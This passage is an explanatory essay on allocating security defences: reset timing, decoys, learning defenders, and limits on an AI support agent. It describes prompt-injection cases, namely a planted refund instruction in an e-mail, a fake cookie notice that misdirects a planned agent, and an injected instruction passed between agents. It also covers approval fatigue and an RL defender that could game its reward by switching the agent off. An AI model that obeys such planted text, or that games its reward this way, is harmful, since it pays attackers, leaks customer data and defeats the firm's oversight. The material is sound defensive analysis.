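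Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, a regular schedule with a secret, random starting date beats any schedule with the same average rate whose gaps are drawn independently at random. If both sides move every 10 days from random starting dates, the attacker holds the server 50% of the time on average, compared with 63% if the defender resets it at random times at the same average rate.

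Random timing can also help attackers who notice each reset immediately. Suppose they always need four days to get back in. If resets are exactly 10 days apart, they have access for six days in every ten. If the gaps are random but still average 10 days, they have access 67% of the time, because they gain more from the long gaps than they lose from the short ones. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) likewise finds that a regular schedule can be the defender's best response when attackers can see its moves.

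The firm should therefore randomise the timing of its password resets if attackers can learn its schedule but are slow to notice a particular reset. Attackers can notice sooner by trying the stolen password often, but every failed log-in may alert the firm. The firm can also wait a fixed time after each reset and then a random time before the next. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this raised the defender's score by 15–140% over purely random timing, partly because it avoids two resets in quick succession.

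### What resets cost

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to company e-mail accounts. They estimate that a password reset costs $17, based on help-desk calls, and assume that control of an account is worth $2 a day to either side. If the company resets passwords on a fixed 90-day schedule, an attacker who knows the dates controls the account almost permanently, and the company spends about 19 cents a day on resets that achieve almost nothing.

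Random resets improve this only modestly when break-ins are cheap. If a stolen password costs the attacker $8, each reset is worth so little that the company's best policy is to reset only every 145 days on average. The company comes out 12 cents a day ahead, while the attacker makes about $1.55 a day and has the account 88% of the time. If a stolen password costs $20, the company's best policy is to reset every 10 days on average, and the attacker gives up. The underlying prices date from 2004 and 2008, and the $2 is only an illustration, but at other prices there would still be a break-in cost above which the attacker gives up.

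The threshold is easiest to see when resets follow a regular schedule. An attacker who gains G per day and pays C per break-in cannot profit, even with perfect timing, if the defender resets more often than every C/G days. Bowers and colleagues use this to decide how often a company should replace 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. Each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, or $40,000 for the whole set. If stealing the set costs $10,000, the attacker needs three months to recover that. A company that replaces its keys slightly more often can expect a rational attacker to stay away. It pays about $4 per key per year to avoid losses of $200.

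This protection gets more expensive as attacks get cheaper. If stealing the keys cost $1,000, the company would have to replace them about every nine days, which would cost $40 per key per year. If stealing them cost less than $200, replacing them would cost more than the losses it prevented. A company could lower its own costs. Bowers and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. They also suggest splitting a key among several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

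All these calculations assume that the attacker must repeat the full effort of breaking in after every reset. An intruder who has left a hidden way in, or who still has a working exploit, can return with almost no effort. The firm has to close the original hole as well, or it will be paying for resets that only briefly delay the attacker.

### Moving targets

An intruder who gets into one machine usually has to explore the network before reaching anything valuable. *Moving-target defence* changes features such as network addresses or the paths data takes between machines, so that what the intruder has learned goes out of date.

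*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind on a small network with a public web server, an application server and a database. Software changed the paths at fixed intervals, such as every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The attackers knew the network was changing but not how or when, and tried three ways of reaching the database. With the most frequent changes, they succeeded in 4–20% of attempts, depending on the method, and needed 160–311 seconds to complete an attack.

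The defence added little overhead. It never interrupted the service, and the network carried up to 30.9% more data than before, probably because the traffic no longer all used the same path. A network that already spreads its traffic well might not see that gain. On a combined score that Farhad and colleagues designed, the security benefit was 2.1–3.8 times the operating overhead, but this ratio depends on how they weighted the two.

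A 4% success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and a failed one takes as long as the slowest successful one, an attacker needs 25 attempts on average, or a little over two hours. At a 20% success rate, the average is less than half an hour. The moving paths give a security team time to notice the intruder, but they help much less if nobody is watching. Changing paths at fixed intervals may also be a weakness, since an attacker who stayed long enough could learn the timing, as in FlipIt.

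In the three-route example, the method could slow down an attacker crossing the network to reach the database (Route A) or the build server (Route C). It wouldn't protect the AI support agent (Route B), which reads e-mail from anyone who writes to the firm and can therefore be reached without finding a path through the network.

Unpredictable guards have a different weakness, because seeing one guard can tell an attacker where the others aren't. The previous section noted that a single guard who spends two-thirds of shifts at A and one-third at B, in random order, holds the average loss to 2 units. Suppose an attacker can check Route B before choosing. One time in three the guard is there, so the attacker goes to A and takes 6 units. Otherwise the guard must be at A, and the attacker takes 3 units from B. The average loss is

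1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4,

twice what the firm expected.

Xu, Dughmi and colleagues prove in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2018) that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when guards are limited. In their example, two rangers protect four areas and choose at random among three daily plans. A poacher who looks at one particular area in the morning can always identify an unguarded area for the afternoon. They propose using many more plans and choosing the most random mix that still guards each area as often as before. This can't help a firm with one guard, but filters that run on every route at once don't have the problem.

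### Decoys

Attackers can easily recognise honeypots, or decoy machines, that sit apart from a company's real machines. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (Uz Zaman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies decoys placed among the real ones. The attacker in the study has a limited number of new exploits that existing defences can't recognise. An exploit used on a real machine goes unnoticed and can be used again, but one used on a decoy becomes known and stops working.

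As a simple example, suppose an attacker with one exploit can't tell 10 real machines from h decoys and works through them in random order. The attacker breaks into 10/(h + 1) real machines on average before hitting a decoy. One decoy cuts the expected damage from 10 machines to 5, and four decoys cut it to 2.

Those figures depend heavily on how well the decoys are disguised. If the attacker recognises each of the four decoys with 80% probability and avoids it, the expected damage is 6.7 machines instead of 2. The figures also depend on new exploits being scarce. With four exploits instead of one, and perfect disguises, the attacker would get into 8 of the 10 real machines on average. If AI makes exploits much cheaper to develop, as recent tests suggest it might, a decoy will still raise the alarm, but using up one of the attacker's exploits will matter less.

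Decoys cost money but do no productive work, and convincing ones cost more. Uz Zaman and colleagues prove that finding the best arrangement within a budget is computationally hard, and give a faster method that finds one close to the best. They tested their ideas only in simulation, so their results don't show how often decoys fool experienced human intruders, which matters more to a firm than finding the best arrangement.

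### Learning from attacks

Resets, moving paths and decoys all require some knowledge of the attacker. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) makes this objection to FlipIt and proposes learning the best timing from experience. A firm can learn where to place its reinforcement in the same way.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that reactive defence, in which a firm strengthens whatever attackers hit last, can work well if the firm reacts gradually. Security managers often look down on this approach. Yet over many attacks, a learning defender does nearly as well as the best fixed plan, even though choosing that plan would require knowing all the attacks in advance. The result holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender learns, and it doesn't require the attacker to be rational.

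The method, called multiplicative weights, works as follows in the three-route example:

1. Start with a third of the reinforcement on each route.
2. After an attack on a route worth v units when unprotected, multiply that route's share by (1 + s)^(v/6), where s sets the speed of learning. The 6 is the largest possible loss.
3. Divide all three shares by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

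For n routes and T attacks, the recommended speed is s = √(2 ln n / T), which is 0.148 for three routes and 100 attacks. At that speed, one attack on the database raises the database's share of the reinforcement from 33% to 36%, and about 10 in a row raise it to two-thirds. The recommended speed is low because a defender who moved the whole budget after every attack would always be protecting the previous target.

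The extra loss compared with the best fixed plan is known as *regret*. Barth and colleagues use a bound from earlier research on machine learning, by which the average regret per attack is at most

largest loss × (√(ln n / 2T) + ln n / T).

With three routes, a largest loss of 6 units and 100 attacks, the first term is 0.44 and the second is 0.07, so the average regret is at most 0.51 units.

| Number of attacks | Most the firm can lose per attack beyond the best fixed plan |
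|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |

This guarantee is strong over 100 attacks. If attackers keep to their old habits of 10%, 60% and 30%, the best fixed plan puts everything on the support agent and loses 1.2 units per attack. The learning firm loses at most 1.71, less than the 2 it would lose with the cautious placement. If attackers switch freely, the learning firm loses at most 2.51, because the cautious placement loses 2 whatever they do. The firm gets most of the benefit of either plan without having to predict which kind of attacker it will face.

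Learning also helps with the incomplete list of routes, which was probably the weakest part of the calculated placements. Barth and colleagues have a version of the method that starts with no list and adds each route when an attacker first uses it. The firm doesn't need to know what attackers want, either. If ten routes look the same but only one leads to anything valuable, a fixed plan might spread the budget evenly and put only a tenth on the right one. A learning defender sees where the attacks go and moves the budget there.

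### Where the guarantee stops

The bound for a single attack is 11 units, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A firm that starts with no list of routes leaves the database unprotected until someone attacks it, so the first theft costs the full 6 units. What the firm learns from that theft won't help customers whose records are already for sale. Even over 100 attacks, a regret of 0.51 units per attack adds up to $5.1 million. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only firms that can survive several attacks and can move their budget without penalty.

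The method also requires the firm to detect the attacks. If someone copies the database unnoticed, the firm learns nothing from it, and the method keeps moving reinforcement towards the refund fraud that the firm can detect.

The comparison with the best fixed plan can also mislead, because the bound assumes that the same attacks would have happened under that plan. An adaptive attacker would have responded to it differently. Suppose each attack costs the attacker 2.2 units. Under the cautious placement, every route pays the attacker only 2 units, so a rational attacker stays away and the firm loses nothing. If the firm instead starts with equal shares and learns as described above, attackers who always choose the best-paying route will attack 33 times before no route is worth the cost, and the firm will lose about 84 units, or $8.4 million. The regret calculation still counts a loss of 2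 units under the cautious placement for each of those 33 attacks, although none would have happened.

The comparison can also make a fixed plan look too good if attackers who saw that plan would have switched to another route. Low regret therefore means that the firm responded sensibly to the attacks it got, though a different defence might have discouraged them.

### Defenders trained by trial and error

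Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards for its actions and making it more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Besides reallocating a budget, a defender trained this way can inspect a machine, remove an intruder, restore a clean copy or set up a decoy, all faster than a person can. Because these programs make many mistakes early in training, researchers train them in simulated networks.

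The most popular simulator, CAGE-2, models a company network with a critical server in its innermost part. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, count more than 35 published methods for defending it. CAGE-2's standard reward subtracts points for some defensive actions, such as restoring a machine, and for each compromised machine, depending on where it is in the network. The designers have to decide how large each penalty should be.

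Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether a simpler reward would work better than detailed ones. The simpler reward gives the defender a point only when the network is in a good state. In Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, that means no machines are compromised. In CAGE-2, the attacker must also still be confined to the outermost part of the network. They trained each version 25 times and tested it in 1,000 simulated attacks, counting compromised machines at each step, including those the defender cleaned up before the step ended, which the usual scores miss.

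| Simulator and reward | Average number compromised | Average in the worst 5% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan, simple | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Yawning Titan, detailed | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| CAGE-2, simple | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| CAGE-2, standard | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the simple reward was much better by both measures. In CAGE-2, its average was slightly better, but its result in the worst 5% of cases (the last column, CVaR at α = 0.05) was considerably worse. A designer who minimises expected loss in CAGE-2 would therefore choose a different defender from one who minimises CVaR. A designer who minimises a weighted mixture of the two would choose the standard reward if CVaR received more than about a tenth of the weight.

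Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards produce lower-risk defenders. Their Yawning Titan results support this, but the CAGE-2 figures for the worst 5% don't. One problem is that the count gives every machine equal weight. With the simple reward, attackers gained high-level control of machines in the two inner parts of the network 1.6 times per test on average, compared with about 30 times with the standard reward. But they disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per test with the simple reward, compared with 0.03 with the standard one. A firm that could be ruined by losing that server should probably prefer the standard reward, despite its worse average.

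Even the order of moves in the simulator matters. In a 50-machine network, defenders trained with the most successful reward kept the average to 0.9 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first in each step. When the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 18. The best of the 25 trained defenders still achieved 0.94, so the high average came from training runs that turned out badly. A firm buying such a defender would want to know how that particular one performed.

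### When attackers gain new abilities

In CAGE-2, attackers normally follow a fixed script. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) replaced them with attackers trained to beat a particular defender. It also gave some of the attackers new abilities. One was to flood a machine with traffic until its services stopped working. The other was a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%.

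They measured success as the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server. Two strong defenders, including the winner of the original CAGE-2 competition, had allowed the scripted attackers no success at all. The results for the other, a newer defender called KEEP, were as follows:

| Attacker's new abilities | Success against the original KEEP | Success after KEEP was retrained |
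|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy exploit | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

The competition winner did worse. A trained attacker disrupted the server in 66% of steps by learning to use its existing abilities better. The winner's perfect record had shown only that it could beat two particular scripts. An attacker trained with the simulator's own reward succeeded in 3% of steps against the same defender, so a test with a learning attacker can still be far too easy if the attacker learns badly.

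Retraining KEEP sacrificed little performance against the old attackers. Against one of the scripts, its penalty rose from 14.9 points to between 17.8 and 24.9, depending on which new abilities it had trained against. That increase is noticeable, but much smaller than the improvement against the trained attacker with both abilities, where its penalty fell from 894 points to 40.

Potteiger and colleagues report no further round in which the attackers trained against the new KEEP, so the zeros in the last column come from attackers who hadn't yet had a chance to respond. The retraining also depended on knowing what the new abilities were, and a real defender might first learn of a new method by losing to it. Experts also had to lay out the stages of a successful attack by hand.

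### What simulated attackers leave out

One remedy is to train a defender and an attacker against each other repeatedly, as Hammar and Stadler (2023) do in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*. They base their simulation on measurements from a working replica of a company's network, which makes it more realistic than an invented one. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, but it learns only when to start and stop an intrusion. In between, it follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it can't find another way in.

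*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in simulators that 25 specialists identified at a workshop. Many simulators make the sides take turns, while real attackers can act at any time. Each simulated attack starts from a clean network and ends after a set number of steps, so the defender never faces an intruder who broke in months earlier. Some simulators also give the defender information that no monitoring tool could reliably provide, such as which machines are compromised.

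Training also has to account for ordinary users, because a defender trained in a network with no employees might learn to stop intruders by disconnecting machines that people need. In the three-route example, a program could prevent all refund fraud by switching off the support agent, and it would look perfect unless its reward penalised it for leaving customers without an answer.

Better simulators are possible but take a lot of work to build. Hicks and colleagues mention a British government programme that, after extensive engineering, had some success in moving a defender from a simulation to a realistic system. They recommend simulating attackers that vary their strategies and learn alongside the defender, and suggest using language-model agents to play them. Such agents would more closely resemble the AI-assisted attackers described earlier.

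### Misleading a defence that learns

Attackers can influence a defence that learns from their attacks. Suppose the firm uses multiplicative weights, starting from equal shares, and fraudsters attack the support agent 30 times. The database's share of the reinforcement falls from 33% to 10%, so a theft from it would now cause a loss of 5.4 units instead of 4. The regret bound still holds, because it applies to any sequence of attacks, including a deceptive one. But it limits only the average regret, and the attackers may care only about the last attack.

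Misleading the firm with real attacks is expensive if the attackers have to pay for each one, but failed attempts are much cheaper. If the firm's software counts every blocked e-mail as an attack, 30 blocked messages would shift the reinforcement as much as 30 real attacks. The firm should therefore give more weight to confirmed losses than to alerts, even though it will then learn more slowly.

The same trick works against a defender who studies what attackers seem to be watching. Xu and colleagues tested physical patrol plans that moved guards towards places where information seemed to be leaking. Attackers who misled the defender about what they were watching could draw guards away from their real targets and cause significant losses. This is one reason Xu and colleagues prefer a highly random plan that doesn't depend on a model of what attackers can see.

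Programs trained by reinforcement learning are also vulnerable because they act on alerts and logs that an intruder may be able to alter. Hicks and colleagues point to FARLAND, a simulator in which attackers manipulate what the defender sees as well as trying to break in. A defender trained there gets some practice with false information, but real attackers may use tricks that the simulator doesn't include.

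The simplest safeguard is to let the software move only part of the budget. Suppose the firm keeps half a unit permanently on the database and lets the software move the other half in response to attacks. No attack on a listed route, including the first, can then cause a loss of more than 3 units, however badly attackers mislead the software. If attackers keep to their old habits, the movable half will gradually shift towards the support agent, and the average loss will approach 1.8 units. If they switch freely, the firm can still reach the placement that limits every loss to 2 units, because that placement needs only another sixth of a unit on the database and a third on the support agent.

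## Limit what a successful attack on an AI agent can do

Nobody can say how often a filter will stop people from tricking the firm's AI support agent (Route B), but the firm can look up exactly which records the agent is allowed to read, which addresses it can write to and which refunds it can pay. The firm chose those permissions and can reduce them without estimating anything about attackers.

### How attackers borrow an agent's access

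Suppose an e-mail to the support agent contains a complaint and, further down, text that looks like an instruction from the firm to pay a large refund. The agent's model receives the firm's real instructions and the customer's e-mail as one stream of text. If the model follows the planted instruction, the agent uses its valid credentials to pay the refund. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken into a machine, and the firm's records show an authorised agent making a permitted payment.

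In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a box on a web page. Developers learned to send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Designers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker can use the agent's tools.

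David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would make the support agent useless, because its job is to pay refunds to strangers, who can't issue refunds themselves. A limit on payments is a compromise between following the rule and letting the agent do its job.

### A refund cap

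Suppose the firm gives the agent a refund budget of $30,000. Once the agent has spent it, the payment system refuses further refunds until an employee has checked the recent ones and renewed the budget. However often attackers fool the agent, it can't pay out more than 0.3 units between checks, compared with the 3 units that an attack on Route B used to cost.

To match the cap's expected loss, a filter would have to keep the attacker's chance of ever succeeding below 10%. Against 100 independent tries, it would have to stop 99.9% of them, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published filters far more often than that. Even a filter that good would leave a 10% chance of losing all 3 units, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 would still be 3, compared with 0.3 with the cap.

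The cap also lets the firm move the reinforcement it had placed on B. The unprotected losses are now 6 on Route A (the customer database), 0.3 on B and 2 on Route C (the build server). The firm first puts two-thirds of a unit on A, which lowers the loss there to 2, the same as on C. It then spends the rest of the budget reducing both losses equally, ending with three-quarters of a unit on A and one-quarter on C.

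| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Shares on A, B and C | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 |
| Largest loss on any route | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average loss if attackers keep their old habits | 2.0 | 0.78 |

Before the cap, the cautious placement did 0.8 units worse than putting everything on B if attackers kept their old habits. Now no placement does better than 0.78 against those attackers, and the cautious placement matches that. The exact tie depends on the example's numbers, but a cap on the most popular route will often have a similar effect, because that route was the main reason to gamble on attackers keeping their habits.

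The cap limits what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. OpenAI advises companies to enforce limits as close as possible to the effect, which here means in the payment system. Telling the agent not to spend more than $30,000 would only add another instruction that the attacker could try to override.

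### What the cap costs and leaves out

Suppose the agent normally pays 200 refunds a day, averaging $50 each. That comes to $10,000 a day, so with a daily check the agent would rarely reach the cap. If each check takes an employee an hour and costs $40, the firm spends $14,600 a year, or about 0.15 units. The cap lowers the guaranteed loss by 0.5 units per attack, so it pays for itself if the firm expects at least one attack every three years.

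More customers would have to wait on a bad day. After a faulty batch of products, for example, customers might claim $50,000 in one day, and about two in five would wait for an employee. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose, which would make honest customers wait while the firm dealt with the fraud. The firm would then suffer a small theft and a delay instead of a large theft, which is usually better for a shop, though perhaps not for a hospital's ordering system.

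A dollar cap also limits only monetary losses. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The payment is within the agent's limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

Private data is a bigger gap. If the support agent can look up any customer, an attacker who tricks it may be able to copy the database, and Route B would be worth about 6 units regardless of the refund cap. The firm would then have to split its reinforcement equally between A and B, and its guaranteed loss would rise from 1.5 units to 3. It can avoid this by letting the agent read only the records of the customer it is helping, with ordinary software enforcing the limit.

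### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to find agents that need such restrictions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that a spam message tricks into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. Any of these would prevent the theft, however persuasive the spam message was.

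The support agent has all three properties and would be less useful if it lost any of them. If it couldn't read strangers' e-mails, it would have nothing to answer. Without access to orders it couldn't check a claim, and without the power to pay it could only draft refunds for an employee. The Rule of Two also treats an agent that can pay out $20 the same as one that can pay out $300,000. With a cap on payouts, the firm can let the agent keep a limited power to pay.

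Meta warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also applies only "within one session", so an agent could save notes on a hostile e-mail in one session and read them in a later session with different permissions. OpenAI lists this kind of lasting influence among the failures to test for.

### Designs that keep planted text away from decisions

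Some designs go further and prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that achieve at least part of this by making the agent less flexible.

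| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the wrong action from the list | Anything that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an e-mail | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
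| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't break down into such answers |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt what the second model returns | Tasks where the untrusted text has to supply the instructions |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Corrupt values inside the program | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
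| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step | Replies that depend on the customer's exact words |

The action selector would suit most of the firm's refunds. The agent could refund a returned order to the card used to pay for it, send a return label or pass the customer to a person. The order record would supply the amount and the card, so the worst an e-mail could do is trigger a refund that the customer didn't deserve. But the agent could no longer offer 20% off to someone whose table arrived scratched.

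### CaMeL

The best-known of the more flexible designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels that record where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
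2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an e-mail, a second model extracts it. This model can't use tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against the organisation's rules.

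The resulting security property is called *control-flow integrity*. The agent's tool calls can only follow paths in a program that the planning model wrote from trusted information. Planted text can influence which path the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The labels protect against a subtler attack, in which planted text changes a value, such as the recipient of a private file, without changing the plan.

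CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem for a support agent because the customer may be the attacker. The firm would have to write the trusted request itself, perhaps as a standing instruction to handle each e-mail under the refund policy, and treat everything in the e-mail as untrusted data.

#### Tasks lost

AgentDojo is a standard test with 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of planted attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent.

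That modest loss depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a website sends a log-in code halfway through a purchase. With each of the four models in their main comparison, CaMeL completed none of these tasks and no attack succeeded, the same result as an agent that does nothing. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

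The zero result may understate how well CaMeL can work, because those four models are fairly old and CaMeL needs careful preparation. *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of a test on the same tasks because it would have needed extensive handwritten rules for each setting. Newer models also seem to cope better with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks shared by several agents. CaMeL lowered their success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

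Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in each likely situation. The plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, and the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

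Foerster and colleagues also show that an attacker can misdirect an agent without adding an action to its plan. Nearly every plan for using the web includes a step that closes cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent, following its plan exactly, will click on it and land on the attacker's website.

#### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging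 agent trusts whatever the coordinator tells it, so it also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy of flexible agents where at least one reads untrusted data, some ordinary request will turn that data into another agent's instructions. Their solution is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the software keep anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

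In 4,745 attacked tasks, nine attacks succeeded when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and all nine crossed between agents in this way. None succeeded with separate channels, but those channels lowered the rate of completed professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The attacks were not very demanding, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not prove it would resist stronger ones.

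#### What stays open

Labels tend to spread. A summary that draws on one confidential file becomes confidential, and so does any message based on that summary, until the agent is allowed to send very little. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that a better arrangement of agents reduces the work lost but can't eliminate the loss. Organisations therefore need a controlled way to remove labels, which attackers will have reason to target. Tracking labels also adds to the cost of running an agent. *SPIDES* (2026) estimates that agents that browse the web cost $0.37–$1.42 per task with its protection and $0.17–$0.66 without it.

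Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, list several problems that remain even if the software works perfectly. Someone has to label the data correctly, and a user who pastes in a stranger's text will make it look trusted. Planted text can still produce a misleading summary, which does harm only when a person believes it. Attackers can sometimes infer private information from side effects, such as whether the program stops with an error.

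They think the hardest cases are tasks in which untrusted text has to cause an action, such as adding a meeting requested by e-mail to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval.

### Human approval and how it decays

Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. The firm can cancel a refund that it holds for a day, but it can't recover a customer list once an outsider has it. A person who carefully checked each irreversible action would in principle stop most attacks, but the evidence suggests that people often check less carefully than that.

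Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support a new default, where an automated checker replaces most requests for approval. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. But it is a kind of filter, and an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real cases where the agent had gone too far, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes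 changes themselves.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

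If the firm relied on employee approval instead of a cap, and employees caught 17% of fraudulent refunds, it would still lose about 2.5 units on average from an attack on Route B. If they caught only 5%, it would lose 2.85. Refunds may be easier to judge than computer commands, but approval mainly lowers the chance of a loss and does little to limit its size. The firm should therefore keep the cap even if an employee approves every large refund.

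Modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that more approval requests can make a system less safe because the reviewer tires. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

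The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that people pay more attention when they can see the purpose of what they are approving.

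The firm could send an employee only the few refunds that are large and hard to reverse, and show the amount, the destination and the order on one screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from a quick approval. The firm could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally adding an obviously false refund. If the employee approves it, the firm learns, without losing much, that the approval step isn't working.

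### The time limit for containment

When a cap or an approval fails, the firm can still limit the damage by stopping the agent quickly enough:

time to detect + time to respond < time the attacker needs to do unacceptable harm.

Suppose the firm has left the support agent with access to all 500,000 customer records, and the agent can read 20 a second. An attacker who controls it needs just under 7 hours to copy everything. If the firm notices after 2 hours and takes another hour to stop the agent, it saves the rest of the database, but the attacker already has 216,000 records. If the firm can't accept losing more than 20,000, it has to stop the agent within about 17 minutes. Limiting the agent to one record a second would give the firm about five and a half hours, and the attacker would get 10,800 records in the 3 hours the firm takes.

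OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A temporary credential that the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops. In the example without the speed limit, a stolen credential that stayed valid for 5 hours after the agent stopped would give the attacker 8 hours in total, enough to copy the whole database. The response time therefore lasts until the last credential stops working.

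People often can't respond fast enough, especially when criminals can hand over access to a second group in 22 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people have more activity to oversee as the number of agents grows. OpenAI recommends automating only narrow responses that the organisation has approved in advance, and leaving serious or unclear cases to people. For example, it would be reasonable to pause refunds automatically for an hour, but not to close every customer's account.

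### Permissions to check and signs of trouble

For each agent, someone who didn't build it should go through the following:

- **Input:** Whose text can reach the agent, including through attachments, web pages and its own saved notes?
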